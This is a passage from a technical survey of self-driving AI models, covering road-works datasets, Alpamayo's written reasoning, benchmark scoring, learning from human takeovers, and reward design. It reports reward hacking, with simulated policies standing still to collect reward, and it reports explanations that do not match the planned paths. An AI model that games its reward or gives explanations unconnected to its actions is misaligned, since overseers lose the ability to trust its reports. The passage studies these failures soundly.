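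Extra weight also distorts estimates of risk. Suppose developers show a model ten times as many queueing trucks as the fleet meets. Where the true chance of a queue is 0.1%, the model will estimate about 1%. In the previous section's example, the car should pass the truck if the chance of a queue is below 0.15% and ask if it is above, so this car would ask needlessly. Developers can correct the estimate by dividing the odds by ten, but only if they know the weights and the model learned the odds accurately.

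### Training on road works

Ghosh and colleagues' ROADWork dataset contains 7,416 images from 18 American cities. The researchers took about a third of them in and around Pittsburgh with a phone mounted in a car, and picked the rest from road-inspection videos. They labelled 15 kinds of object, including cones, barriers, workers and arrow boards, as well as 360 different sign texts. One person wrote all the scene descriptions to keep the vocabulary consistent.

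The results show how little general models had learned about road works:

| Task | Score | Best general model | Best model trained on ROADWork |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding road-work objects | Average precision | 4.2 | 30.4 |
| Finding specific signs | Average precision | 1.1 | 25.0 |
| Describing the scene | SPICE | 9.9 | 46.6 |

Average precision runs from 0 to 100, and is higher when a detector finds more of the objects with fewer false alarms. SPICE compares the objects and relations in a generated description with those in a human-written one. The general models date from before 2025, and current ones may do better without training for this task. Even the trained detectors were far from reliable, and they were less accurate in cities they had not trained on, where barriers and vertical panels look different. The trained description model also described objects that were not in the scene,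 though less often when the researchers also gave it the detector's findings.

The researchers improved the reading of signs without retraining the system that reads them. They used their detector to find each sign, then cropped and enlarged it before passing it to that system. For small signs, the share of words read correctly rose from 13% to about 34%, so most distant signs still go unread when the car has to choose a lane.

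Ghosh and colleagues labeled drivable paths by reconstructing the scene from each 30-second clip in three dimensions and projecting the camera's route onto the road. They then trained two versions of a model on these paths to predict the goal, which is the last visible point of the route, and the path leading to it. The part of the model that identifies objects had been trained on ordinary city streets in one version and on ROADWork in the other. The ROADWork version placed 75.3% of its paths within half a degree of the recorded ones, compared with 67.2% for the other version. It placed 53.6% of its goals within the same margin, an improvement of 9.9 percentage points.

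The angular measure is much stricter sideways than lengthwise. For a camera 1.4 metres above the road, an error of half a degree at 30 metres is about a quarter of a metre to the side but about seven metres further along the road, so a path could score well and still stop beyond the worker. The model also failed in heavily blocked work zones. In one sequence, it predicted a path that would have hit work-zone objects, then corrected the path as the car got closer to them.

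Driving through road works takes more than recognising every object. In one sequence from the dataset, a worker turns a sign from "STOP" to "SLOW" while a truck is coming through. The car has to wait for the sign to change and the truck to pass, although the objects around it barely change. The dataset records only one path per scene, and nearly all the images show daytime scenes in good weather.

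### Maps and notices of planned works

Road authorities often know about closures before a car arrives. Developers can supply a closure map or a notice of planned works as an input alongside the navigation command. Ghosh and colleagues cite earlier projects that added road works to ordinary and high-definition maps.

A roadwork notice is most useful as evidence about what the cameras cannot determine. Suppose 5% of stopped trucks belong to a road crew, and a notice for that street and day is ten times as likely when a crew is there as when it is not. The notice should then raise the car's estimate that the truck belongs to a crew to about 34%. At that level, the car should look for a flagger but not drive as if the lane were closed. Crews sometimes start late or finish early, and emergency repairs may have no notice. A model trained only with accurate notices could learn to follow the notice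 instead of the cones, so training should include notices that are missing or wrong.

Neither ROADWork nor Waymo's dataset tests closure notices, but NVIDIA tested another kind of advance information, the planned route. Adding it lowered the path error of a small Alpamayo model by 14%, from 0.971 to 0.834 metres. Written reasoning, the main innovation in that model, lowered the error by less than 5% on the same scenes. Information from outside the car may therefore improve a plan more easily than more elaborate reasoning about the images.

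### EMMA and the first written explanations

A vision-language-action model takes in camera images, can reason in text, and outputs a driving plan. Developers usually start with a language model already trained on internet text and images, hoping this gives it some information about things like flaggers and fallen ladders before they train it on driving data.

Hwang and colleagues built EMMA, an early Waymo driving model, by adapting a small Gemini model and training it on 24 million driving scenarios. EMMA writes the car's path as text, with each point as a pair of coordinates. Training raises the probability of the digits in the path the car took in the recording. In one example, cones block the car's lane, and the predicted path goes around them through the oncoming lane. In another, the model follows a traffic controller's signal to proceed.

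The researchers also trained EMMA to write a rationale with four parts: a description of the scene, the critical objects and their positions, what those objects are doing, and a driving decision. Software generated the rationales used for training, deriving the decision from the path the car later took. Together, the last three parts improved planning by 6.7%, while the scene description made no difference. Whether the model wrote the rationale before or after the path also made no significant difference. The gain therefore seems to come from training on the rationales, since a path written first cannot depend on a rationale written after it.

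In one experiment, the researchers showed people a single picture of each scene and asked whether the road was temporarily blocked. People could answer yes, no or unsure, but EMMA had to answer yes or no. After basic training, EMMA did better than people when "unsure" counted as a mistake, and worse when the researchers left out the pictures that had made people unsure. More training on road layouts improved its results. But EMMA had no way to express doubt about the pictures that left people unsure, which are the ones where a car might need to wait or ask for help.

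EMMA could not use lidar or radar, and it needed more computing power than conventional driving software.

### Alpamayo

NVIDIA's Alpamayo models write text and plan the driving separately. They first turn images into tokens, the units that a language model processes. Each token summarises an area of 28 by 28 pixels, so a picture of 448 by 280 pixels becomes 16 × 10 = 160 tokens. At that size, a 45-centimetre stop/slow sign 30 metres away would be only about three pixels wide in the 120-degree camera and 13 in the 30-degree one. If the image is too coarse to show the word on the sign, the model can't reason about it. NVIDIA also tested ways to compress several cameras' images together. One needed only eight tokens per image and lost no accuracy on NVIDIA's general driving test, but that test averages over ordinary driving and may not reveal the loss of a small sign.

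The second step is the explanation, which NVIDIA calls a "chain of causation". Human labellers watch two seconds of video and mark what could affect the driver's choice. They then watch the next six seconds, choose the decision from a fixed list, and write a short reason that uses only evidence from the first two seconds. Software built on OpenAI's GPT-5 labels most of the 700,000 clips in a similar way.

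The rules prevent explanations that rely on later events, but the reasons they allow can leave out why waiting is right. When a driver is queuing at a red light, the labeller should give the stopped vehicle ahead as the reason, not the light, yet "the truck ahead has stopped" is equally true of a parked truck. Labellers also choose the decision after seeing what happened next, so the model may learn to give one definite reason for a scene that supported two interpretations. Labellers can limit this problem by tagging an object's behaviour as highly uncertain or marking a cause as unobserved, but the 15 decisions they can choose from do not include asking for help.

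The third step ties the explanation to the path. During training, the model learns to predict the text and then the car's controls, which are 64 pairs of acceleration and curvature at intervals of a tenth of a second. The loss for one example is

−log P(text | images, motion) − log P(controls | images, motion, text)

The second term lets the controls depend on the text but does not require them to. If the images alone are enough to predict the recorded path, the model can reach a low loss while making little use of its own explanation.

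A separate network, the action expert, produces the final path. In training, it receives a mixture of random noise and the recorded controls, and learns the direction that leads from the noise to the controls. On the road, it starts from pure noise and moves in that direction in five or ten small steps. Different noise can lead to different paths, so the same scene can produce one path that waits and another that passes, rather than an average of the two. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) explains that every layer of this network can access the language model's internal data on the images, the past motion and the written reasoning. The path can therefore draw on the images directly.

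On difficult recorded scenes, the written reasoning lowered the average path error from 0.994 to 0.868 metres. The model generates six paths, and this error counts only the one closest to the recording. A real car has to choose one path, and in an ambiguous scene it may choose a wrong one even when another of the six is right. In a related test of a model of the same size, the most likely of the six paths was off by about two metres.

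The model takes 99 milliseconds to produce a plan on a powerful graphics card, including 70 milliseconds to generate the text. NVIDIA also drove a test car through city streets without human intervention, but does not report the distance.

### Rewarding explanations that match the path

Imitation can teach a model to write plausible reasons that don't match its path. NVIDIA therefore added a stage of reinforcement learning, in which the model makes several attempts at each scene and receives a reward for each. If attempt i gets the reward rᵢ and the group's average is r̄, its advantage is

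Aᵢ = rᵢ − r̄

Training makes attempts with a high advantage more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

The reward has three parts. A second AI model grades the explanation from 0 to 5 by comparing it with the labelled one. A set of rules converts the path into simple actions, such as braking or steering left, and gives one point if they match the explanation and none if they don't. The last part penalises collisions, jerky driving and distance from the human path. NVIDIA tested the parts on a small version of Alpamayo:

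| Training | Path error | Explanation grade | Match between text and path | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 2.12 m | 3.1 | 0.62 | 6.9% |
| Plus explanation reward | 2.19 m | 4.5 | 0.53 | 5.8% |
| Plus matching reward | 1.92 m | 4.5 | 0.85 | 6.2% |
| Plus safety reward | 1.94 m | 4.4 | 0.83 | 3.7% |

The second row shows the risk of judging a car by what it writes. The car's explanations got much better grades, but they matched its paths less often, and the paths became slightly less accurate. The matching reward fixed this, and the safety reward then cut close encounters by about 40%.

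NVIDIA has since released some of these models for others to test. The released version of Alpamayo-R1 was trained only by imitation, while its 2026 successor, Alpamayo 1.5, was also trained with reinforcement learning, according to *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026).

### Scoring more than one acceptable path

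The usual open-loop test compares a model's plan with the path the recorded driver took. If the driver waited behind a truck, a plan to pass it gets a large error even if passing was safe. Xu and colleagues built Waymo's end-to-end dataset partly to fix this. It contains 4,021 segments of rare driving situations, each 20 seconds long with images from eight cameras, and the model must plan the next five seconds.

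For each scene, software generates up to 64 possible paths, and trained raters choose three different ones. Each path starts with 10 points. The raters deduct two points for a problem with safety, legality or reaction time, and one for needless braking or inefficiency. They deduct more if a path has several faults. At least one of the three paths must score 6 or more.

The model's plan then gets the rating of a path that it follows closely enough. At about 25 mph or more, it has to be within 1 metre sideways and 4 metres lengthwise after three seconds, and within 1.8 and 7.2 metres after five. At walking pace these limits are half as large. If the plan misses a limit, the score is

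rating × 0.1^(d − 1)

where d is the larger of the two errors, each divided by its limit. A plan that misses a path rated 10 by 20% of the limit gets 6.3. The final score uses the best match among the three paths at each time, averages the two times, and raises any result below 4 to 4.

If the raters give 10 for waiting behind the truck and 9 for passing it, a model that passes scores 9, even if it ends up 20 metres from where the recorded car stopped. A model that stops halfway out, near neither path, scores 4. Across 19 entries to Waymo's public competition, a smaller distance error was only weakly correlated with a better rating. One model, WayNet, was among the closest to the recorded paths but scored well below most others.

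In results Xu and colleagues published in October 2025, the model Poutine had the highest rating score, 7.986. UniPlan scored 7.779, HMVLM 7.736 and AutoVLA 7.556. Poutine and AutoVLA both write out their reasoning and used reinforcement learning, but Poutine's reward was the rating score, while AutoVLA's was the distance to the recorded path. The researchers credit much of Poutine's larger gain to that choice. The two models also differed in their training data, and a model trained on the score may partly learn to raise it without driving better.

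The minimum score of 4 makes the average hard to interpret. A model that scored 10 in two-thirds of the scenes and 4 in the rest would average 8, slightly above the leader. A plan that no rater considered can also get the same score as one that raters thought dangerous. For a car that has to decide whether to ask for help, the number of very bad plans and whether the car could have detected that they were bad matter more than the average.

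The navigation command can also reveal part of the answer. Xu and colleagues derived it from the car's route over the next ten seconds, so if a closure forced the driver to turn off, the command already includes the turn. It does not include smaller manoeuvres, so a model still has to choose whether to go round a truck.

### What recorded scenes cannot test

In an open-loop test, the model's plan never moves the car. Each new scene starts from the recorded driver's position, so the test cannot show whether the car would recover after drifting towards the cones, or how small errors would build up. It also can't reward the model for moving to get a better view, because the model gets the same recorded images whether it plans to edge towards the centre line to see past the truck or to stay put.

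In closed-loop tests, the car's actions change what happens next. NVIDIA ran Alpamayo-R1 through 75 difficult simulated scenes. It left the drivable area in 11% of them, compared with 17% for a version without written reasoning. Close encounters fell from 4% to 3%, but the margins of error were two or three percentage points, so this drop may be chance. The distance driven between at-fault events hardly changed.

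The simulation was limited for ambiguous scenes because other road users repeated their recorded movements whatever the car did. NVIDIA also left out events where the car strayed more than four metres from the recorded path, because the simulated images become less reliable beyond that distance. If the recorded driver waited and the model chose to pass, the test could miss some of the consequences.

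### Whether the explanation causes the action

A model can write a correct explanation and plan a good path without using the explanation to plan the path. Gammelli and Pavone (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, distinguish functional reasoning, which improves the driving, from faithful reasoning, which reflects how the model reached its decision. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey, notes that some designs plan the path without using a written explanation, partly because long explanations are too slow for real-time driving.

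Alpamayo does write the text first. *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* (2026) describes how the open-source version processes the images, writes its reasoning and then generates a path. The paper also asserts that the path correctly reflects the reasoning. Manalu and colleagues tested that claim on four driving models, including two from the Alpamayo family.

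The first test kept the images the same and changed the model's explanation, for example by turning "nudge left" into "nudge right", then compared the effect with that of a harmless rewording. In Alpamayo 1.5, the most effective of these changes moved the path by an average of 0.64 metres more than the rewording did. Blanking the cameras moved it by 3.28 metres. In two other models, AutoVLA and ORION, deleting the explanation or replacing it with filler had a much larger effect than changing its meaning.

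Next they removed from the images the object that the model had named as its reason. The new explanations consistently stopped mentioning it, which suggests that the text depends on what the cameras show. The paths did not always change to match the new explanations. In one case, Alpamayo 1.5 first wrote that it would nudge right because of a stopped truck. With the truck removed, it wrote that it would nudge left for another vehicle, but its path stayed almost the same.

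The researchers also checked unedited explanations that mentioned left or right. Alpamayo 1.5's path ended on the stated side in 71 of 155 scenes, no better than chance. AutoVLA's did so in 187 of 202 scenes on one dataset and 66 of 74 on another. The comparison may be unfair to Alpamayo, because the test measures only where the path ends. In NVIDIA's list of decisions, a nudge is a temporary move after which the car returns to its position, so a nudge that matches the explanation could end on either side. AutoVLA's left and right paths ended about seven metres apart on the first dataset, which suggests that many were turns. Even so, Alpamayo's result is hard to reconcile with a reward that was meant to make the text and the path agree.

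When the link between text and path is weak, an engineer can't rely on a sensible explanation as evidence that the car responded to the right thing, or would do so again at the next set of cones. A weak link is not always dangerous, because the car should follow the cameras if they show a clear obstacle and the explanation is wrong. Further training can strengthen the link somewhat. Gammelli and Pavone improved faithfulness by 4% over the best existing alignment method and by 18% over training on path error, while driving performance stayed competitive.

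## Learning from the moments when people stepped in

A model that copies human drivers trains only on recordings of situations that human drivers got into. When it makes a small mistake, it reaches a situation that the recordings cover less well, so another mistake becomes more likely. For example, if the model steers slightly too close to a row of cones, few recordings show how to get back, because the recorded drivers seldom got that close. Developers can fill this gap with records of what people did when they took over from the car or answered its request for help.

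### How errors add up

Researchers call a trained model that chooses actions a policy. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how badly a copied policy can do. Suppose it disagrees with the human in a share ε of the situations that the human met. A drive consists of T decisions, and each can cost at most 1. The policy's expected cost then exceeds the human's by at most

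εT²

Each of the T decisions has about an ε chance of being the first mistake, and in the worst case that mistake spoils every later decision, of which there are at most T. This limits the average number of bad decisions to εT², which is 10 when ε = 0.001 and T = 100. A car that plans ten times a second makes 100 decisions in ten seconds. If it never recovered from its first mistake, it would make about 4.9 bad decisions on average, compared with 0.1 if each mistake stayed isolated.

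Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give a lower limit for a policy whose error rate is ε in the situations it gets into itself:

uεT

Here u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the human makes every later decision. If u is 1, the limit is 0.1, a hundred times lower than before. This assumes ε is the same in both cases, although a learner may get into harder situations than a careful driver does.

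The size of u depends on the mistake. A driver can easily correct a car that has stopped too early behind a parked truck. But if the car has pulled out beside a queue, even an excellent driver may be stuck in the wrong lane for some time. In the worst case u is as large as T, and the two limits are the same. Training on corrections therefore helps most with mistakes that a driver can still undo.

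*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, a 2025 paper on continuous control, reviews theoretical results showing that errors build up less when a policy picks from a set of distinct actions, such as "pass" or "wait". With continuous actions such as steering, errors can grow exponentially. Changing the learning procedure alone cannot prevent this, so developers then have to change the data.

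### DAgger

Ross and colleagues achieved the lower limit with an algorithm called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation:

1. Record an expert and train a first policy to copy the recordings.
2. Let the policy drive. In early rounds, the expert's action can replace the policy's at random moments, to keep it out of hopeless situations.
3. Have the expert label every situation the policy reached with the action the expert would have taken there.
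4. Add these labels to all the earlier data and train a new policy on the whole set.
5. Repeat, then keep the policy that does best on separate test data.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a kart-racing game with a track that floats in space. Ordinary imitation did not improve with more laps of human driving, because the laps were much alike and none included recovering from a mistake. After 15 rounds of DAgger, the kart no longer fell off the track. In a Super Mario game, the policy trained by ordinary imitation often got stuck against obstacles. The expert always jumped from a distance, so the training data had no examples of what to do right next to an obstacle. A self-driving car has a similar problem when it has stopped too close behind a truck to steer around it.

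### Who decides when a person takes over

DAgger works less well with human drivers because in step 3 they have to give steering commands that the car may not follow, and people steer badly when the car does not respond. *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) lets the person decide when to take over and keep full control until handing it back. Only the person's driving during these takeovers becomes new training data.

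Kelly and colleagues tested HG-DAgger on a two-lane road with a stationary car about every 30 metres. The test car was real, but the obstacles were simulated. Over the first 5,000 samples of testing, the policy trained by plain imitation had one collision and left the road six times. The policy trained with DAgger had one collision and left the road once, while the one trained with HG-DAgger did neither. They caution that there was too little driving for firm conclusions.

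The researchers also recorded how uncertain the policy was at each takeover, measured by the disagreement among several networks trained for the same task. They used the average uncertainty over the last quarter of takeovers as a threshold. In simulation, the policy collided about 12 times as often when its uncertainty started above this threshold as when it started below. Besides correcting the driving, takeovers can therefore help set the level of uncertainty at which the car asks for assistance.

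HG-DAgger needs someone who watches constantly and reacts quickly, which a remote assistant does not do. *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) instead lets the learner ask for help, within a budget. The learner asks when a situation is unusually new to it or when its estimated chance of finishing the task is unusually low. With a budget of 1%, the method sets each threshold so that about 1% of the situations the learner has met cross it.

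In a simulated task of fitting a ring over a peg, the trained robot arm succeeded alone in 73 of 100 attempts, compared with 57 for HG-DAgger and 24 for plain imitation. During training, people stepped in 0.88 times per attempt, compared with 1.49 for HG-DAgger, but took about twice as many actions. The experiments used robot arms, which can usually stop and wait for help without blocking traffic.

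### Using the plan that the person rejected

DAgger and its variants learn what the person did but make no use of the plan that made the person step in. Newer methods treat the two as a preference. In Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, the preference part of the loss for one example is

−log σ(β × [log P(human action) − log P(rejected action)])

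where σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the difference counts. The loss falls as the human's action becomes more likely relative to the rejected one.

The method also applies each preference to the next few situations the car would have reached without the takeover. In a driving simulator with a real person supervising, the trained policy completed 76% of its test drives, compared with 46% for the best of the other methods. In a separate test with a computer as the expert, success fell from 81% to 36% when the policy copied the preferred actions and ignored the rejected ones. Extending each preference too far ahead also hurt performance, because the person would have acted differently by then. Cai and colleagues assume the person always knows the right correction.

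In *TakeAD*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) combined DAgger with preferences. They used Bench2Drive, a 220-route simulated test whose driving score combines progress with penalties for violations. After one round, DAgger alone raised the score from 61.82 to 63.64, preferences alone raised it to 63.44, and the two together raised it to 65.85. The score reached 71.39 after four rounds and then levelled off. The researchers attribute the plateau to the underlying model, which could detect traffic lights but did not explicitly recognise whether they were red or green, and more corrections help little when a model lacks the information behind them.

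Many takeovers come after the car should already have reacted. In *Learning from Mistakes*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) therefore labelled the last second before each takeover with a written warning, such as an instruction to stop now to avoid a collision. They then trained the model further by reinforcement learning in reconstructions of the same scenes. The Bench2Drive score rose from 84.79 to 89.72. The expert also took over when the car got stuck by repeatedly missing gaps in traffic. In tests without a rule that nudges a stationary car forward, the share of routes that ran out of time fell from 12.4% to 9.2%, so takeovers can correct a car that waits too long.

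The best results came from training data with 20% takeover scenes and 80% ordinary driving, and the worst from takeover scenes alone.

Another approach turns takeovers into rewards. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes RLIF, an earlier method that gives a penalty when a takeover begins. RLIF needs the decision to step in to be informative, but the person's driving afterwards doesn't have to be nearly perfect. In both Bench2Drive studies, a program with access to the exact position of everything in the simulator decided when to step in, so nerves and inattention didn't affect the decision as they can with a human driver.

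### Takeovers in real traffic

In *Improving While Deployed*, Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2026) used 11,162 takeovers from production cars that drove under human supervision in Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai. Each log covers the 30 seconds before the takeover and the 30 seconds after. About 36% of the raw takeovers concerned navigation, 34% lane changes and 22% obstacles.

Training a car to copy takeover logs directly can teach it to react late. If a six-second recorded path starts three seconds before the takeover, the first half shows the car's mistake and the second half shows the driver's correction. The researchers therefore made versions in which the correction starts 0.5 to 2.5 seconds earlier. Some of these paths left the road, so the researchers also added the model's own alternative plans and variations on those plans.

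The researchers trained a second model to score all these candidate paths. It learned to favour paths close to normal driving and to give the recorded path a lower score if a takeover followed within six seconds. A candidate replaced the recorded path as the training target only in the six seconds before a takeover, and only if its score was clearly higher. That happened in about a third of cases. When the researchers removed these limits, about 78% of the targets changed and the results got slightly worse.

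They tested the retrained model on reconstructions of takeovers that it had not trained on:

| Share of scenes passed | Deployed model | Copying the takeovers | Improved targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scenes | 70.9% | 75.3% | 81.6% |
| Turning left across traffic | 42.6% | 63.8% | 72.3% |
| Passing an obstacle with oncoming traffic | 40.8% | 38.8% | 51.0% |

The scenes in the last row are the most similar to the stopped-truck case. The percentages correspond to 20, 19 and 25 scenes out of 49, so the gain is five scenes. Even the best model failed in about half of them. Ren and colleagues list checks for invalid plans and for collisions with vehicles, obstacles and kerbs, so a car that stayed behind a parked truck indefinitely could pass.

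### From one request to a training example

The Chinese study documents the process for cars with a driver at the wheel. One of its contact addresses is at the carmaker Changan. The equivalent process for a driverless car's request is an inference from these methods and from Waymo's description of its remote sessions. For the stopped truck, a useful record would contain:

| Part of the record | Example | Use |
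|---|---|---|
| Scene | Sensor data from before and after the request | Input to the model |
| Plan not carried out | Pass on the left | Rejected option |
| Human choice | "The truck is in a queue", so stay behind it | Preferred option |
| Outcome | The truck moves off after 40 seconds | Check on the human's answer |

If the assistant says the truck is parked, the car's plan was right and there is no rejected option. The record is still useful because it shows that the car didn't need to ask. Assistants also often describe the scene instead of choosing an action. Developers can use these descriptions to train the software that distinguishes queues from parked vehicles, which may work better on other streets than training the car to copy one path.

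Waymo's cars resolve most requests for help before anyone answers. The records of those requests include no human choice, but they still show what happened next. If a stopped truck moved off with the traffic ahead, for example, it was probably queueing, and the company gets that label without any human work.

Before release, developers can replay the scene to check that the new model stays behind the truck. They also need to test it on scenes in which a similar truck is parked, in case it has learned to wait behind every truck. They should also test it on ordinary scenes that the old model handled well.

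A replay can only approximate what would have happened. *BranchDrive* (2026), a dataset made in the CARLA driving simulator, replays a route once for each of several actions, each lasting 2.5 seconds before an expert program takes over again. Even in simulation, the researchers do not claim that every replay starts from exactly the same state.

### What takeovers and silence leave out

A takeover shows that someone was uneasy, but the car may have done nothing wrong. Suppose the car makes a mistake in one manoeuvre out of 1,000, and the driver takes over in 90% of the bad manoeuvres and 1% of the good ones. The driver will take over about 11 times in 1,000 manoeuvres, and only about one of those takeovers will involve a real mistake. A model that treated every takeover as a mistake would learn mainly what makes drivers nervous. An impatient driver could also teach it to pass trucks that it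 should have stayed behind.

A simulated expert can use a stricter test for when to take over. In *RoG-DAgger* (2026), it does so when a forecast shows that normal emergency braking can no longer prevent a collision. This keeps takeovers prompted by unease out of the data, but it also leaves out cases where the car blocks a street or follows the wrong worker's signal without hitting anything.

The absence of a takeover is even harder to interpret. Ren and colleagues treat driving as a good example if no takeover follows within six seconds, which is reasonable for most driving. But if a car passes a truck without a clear view and the road happens to be empty, the driver may not take over, and the model learns that the pass was fine. In a driverless car, where no assistant is watching between requests for help, the absence of an intervention shows only that the car hadn't requested help.

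Quick confirmations also bias a model towards going ahead. Suppose passing would be wrong in two out of 1,000 scenes of a certain kind, and hurried assistants catch only one of the two. The chance of an error after help is then 0.001, as in the earlier example, so the threshold for asking is still 0.0015. The true risk of 0.002 is above the threshold, so the car should ask for help. But if a refusal is the only sign of a mistake, the assistants' answers record just one mistake in 1,000 scenes. A model trained on them estimates the risk at 0.001, which is below the threshold, and the car stops asking.

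As a car requests help less often, it collects fewer answers about the cases that remain difficult. Kelly and colleagues could not collect the planned number of labels in their last round of training because the policy had learned to avoid most of the situations that led to takeovers. If a fleet drives four million miles a week, meets a certain kind of makeshift signal once per million miles, and requests help with one in ten of them, the company gets an average of one answer every two and a half weeks. The overconfident errors may be among the other nine in ten, where the cars don't request help.

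### Random audits and later labels

The following remedies address these problems in principle; they are inferences, not accounts of what companies do.

A company could have people review a random sample of scenes in which the car went ahead and nobody stepped in. It could review doubtful scenes more often, as long as it recorded the odds of selection. For example, reviewers might check one in 1,000 scenes where the car was confident and one in two where it was doubtful. If they found one error in the confident group and 20 in the doubtful group, the estimated totals would be 1,000 and 40, which would put most of the errors in scenes the car considered easy. But one more error in the confident group would raise that group's estimate to 2,000, so the company would need a larger sample before relying on it.

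Labelling after the fact gives reviewers more time and lets them see whether the truck later moved. The objection to DAgger's labels applies less here, because deciding whether a truck is parked does not require a feel for the steering. But a reviewer who knows that the truck was queueing may call the car's plan an obvious mistake when nothing visible at the time showed it. Reviewers could therefore first judge the scene from what the car had recorded up to that point, then watch the rest. If their first judgement was "unclear" and their second was "queue", the right lesson for the car may be to look again or ask.

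To measure how often assistants confirm carelessly, a company could mix old scenes with known outcomes into their live requests when the extra work would not delay a waiting car. It could also ask assistants what the truck is doing before showing them the car's proposed path, so that they cannot simply agree with it.

A company could keep collecting human answers as the car improves by setting a target rate for requests, as ThriftyDAgger does. If it recalculates the thresholds from recent driving, the car will keep requesting help with the 1% of situations it is least sure about, however reliable it becomes. Those requests would still miss any scene that the car wrongly rates as familiar and safe, which only a random sample can be expected to find.

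## Training and planning tests in simulation

On real streets, a company can label a driving mistake only after one of its cars has made it. In a simulator, a car can pull out past a thousand queues without blocking real traffic, and developers can rerun the same scene to see what would have happened if the car had waited. Developers use simulators to train policies by trial and error and to test planners that prepare for more than one interpretation of a scene.

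### The training loop

Closed-loop training repeats the same steps an enormous number of times:

1. The simulator sets up a scene and gives the policy an observation. This is usually a list of nearby road users with their positions and speeds, plus the lanes and traffic lights, because camera images take far more computing power.
2. The policy chooses an action, such as braking harder or steering slightly left.
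3. The simulator moves everything forward by a fraction of a second and calculates a reward.
4. After a batch of such steps, training adjusts the policy so that actions that led to more reward than expected become more likely.

The policy learns to maximise the return, which is the sum of the rewards r from each step:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount γ is slightly below 1, so a reward counts for less the later it comes. A second network, the critic, estimates the expected return from each situation, and training compares what happened with that estimate. Most of the studies below use proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how much one update can change the policy.

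The reward combines terms for progress, collisions, traffic rules and comfort. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trained policies on a map of Tartu, Estonia. With the weights they used for testing, the main terms were:

| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Reaching the next waypoint | +0.25 |
| Each tenth of a second of moving along the lane | +0.00025 |
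| Colliding with a vehicle at 10 metres per second | −2 |
| Crossing the stop line at a red light | −1 |
| Each tenth of a second of harsh braking, acceleration or cornering | −0.01 |

These numbers imply a tolerance for risk, even if nobody chose it deliberately. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) recommends finding the point at which a reward function makes a risky choice and a safe one equally good, then comparing that risk with what people would accept. A car that stands still for a minute misses 600 × 0.00025 = 0.15 in rewards for moving. A 7.5% chance of the collision in the table lowers the expected reward by the same amount, and human drivers would not take that risk of a crash to save a minute. The full calculation is more complicated, because waiting also delays the waypoints and a collision ends the drive.

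### Penalties for waiting and for crossing the line

Suppose a simulated car comes up behind a stopped truck that is equally likely to be queueing or parked. A queueing truck has a 50% chance of moving off each minute, and a parked one stays for twenty minutes. Pulling out past a queue carries a penalty of 10,000, as in the earlier example. The reward also includes a penalty for each minute the car stands still, whatever the reason, and another for crossing the centre line.

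Every minute that the truck stays put halves the odds that it is queueing. The best policy waits as long as another minute reduces the expected loss from passing a queue by more than the minute itself costs:

| Penalty per minute of standing still | Penalty for crossing the line | Best policy | Chance of a queue when the car passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | Pass after 9 minutes | 0.2% |
| 100 | 50 | Pass after 6 minutes | 1.5% |
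| 500 | 50 | Pass after 4 minutes | 5.9% |
| 10 | 100 | Never pass | – |

When the penalty for standing still rises from 10 to 500 a minute, the car passes five minutes sooner but is about 30 times as likely to be wrong when it does. Doubling the penalty for crossing the line makes it wait behind a parked truck for the whole delivery. After nine minutes, waiting out the other eleven would add a penalty of 110, while passing would add 100 for crossing the line and about 20 for the remaining risk. The car's assessment of the truck is equally good in all four rows, so the differences in behavior come from the penalties.

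A car trained this way can't learn to ask for help unless asking is one of its actions. Suppose it could ask immediately, with a penalty of 5 for asking, and the assistant was wrong once in a thousand times. With the penalties in the first row, asking and following the advice would incur a total penalty of about 50 on average, compared with about 90 for waiting nine minutes and then passing. The policies that Sisask and colleagues trained, like those in the other detailed studies below, could only steer, accelerate and brake.

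### Rewarding habits instead of results

Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving. They judged that at least 13 rewarded habits that usually go with good driving, such as keeping to the middle of the lane, rather than only results. Two penalised any overlap with the oncoming lane, which discourages the car from pulling out to pass a parked truck when it should. Researchers add these extra rewards and penalties because a reward given only at the end of a trip makes it hard to tell which of thousands of actions mattered. The additions speed up learning but can change which policy earns the most reward.

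In *CaRL*, Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) retrained Roach, a well-known policy for the CARLA simulator, and found two cases where it learned to earn rewards by standing still. Roach is rewarded for having the right speed, which is zero at a red light, so some versions learned to stay put when the light turned green and wait for the next red. With larger training batches, the policy learned not to drive at all on many routes, because a stationary car keeps a perfect position in its lane.

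Their alternative rewards only the share of the route that the car completes in each step:

reward = route completed × soft penalties − final penalty

The soft penalties multiply the reward by a factor between 0 and 1 for faults such as speeding. A collision or a red-light violation subtracts 1 from the reward and ends the drive. The car earns rewards only by completing more of the route, up to 100%, so it can't collect them by standing still. On a CARLA test with a driving score out of 100, training with the new reward scored 21 against 34 for Roach's reward with small batches, but 38 against 2 with large ones. With 30 times as much training data as earlier work, the score reached 64. A hand-written planner scored 73, but it had advance information about the kind of scenario it would face.

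This reward has no explicit penalty for waiting, but delay still affects the car's choices. How long the car stays behind a truck would depend on the discount and the time limit, which developers may not consider part of the reward.

### Combining imitation with a reward

Researchers at Waymo tried an early combination of the two kinds of training on a large scale. Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, maximised

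expected return + λ × average log-probability of the human driver's actions

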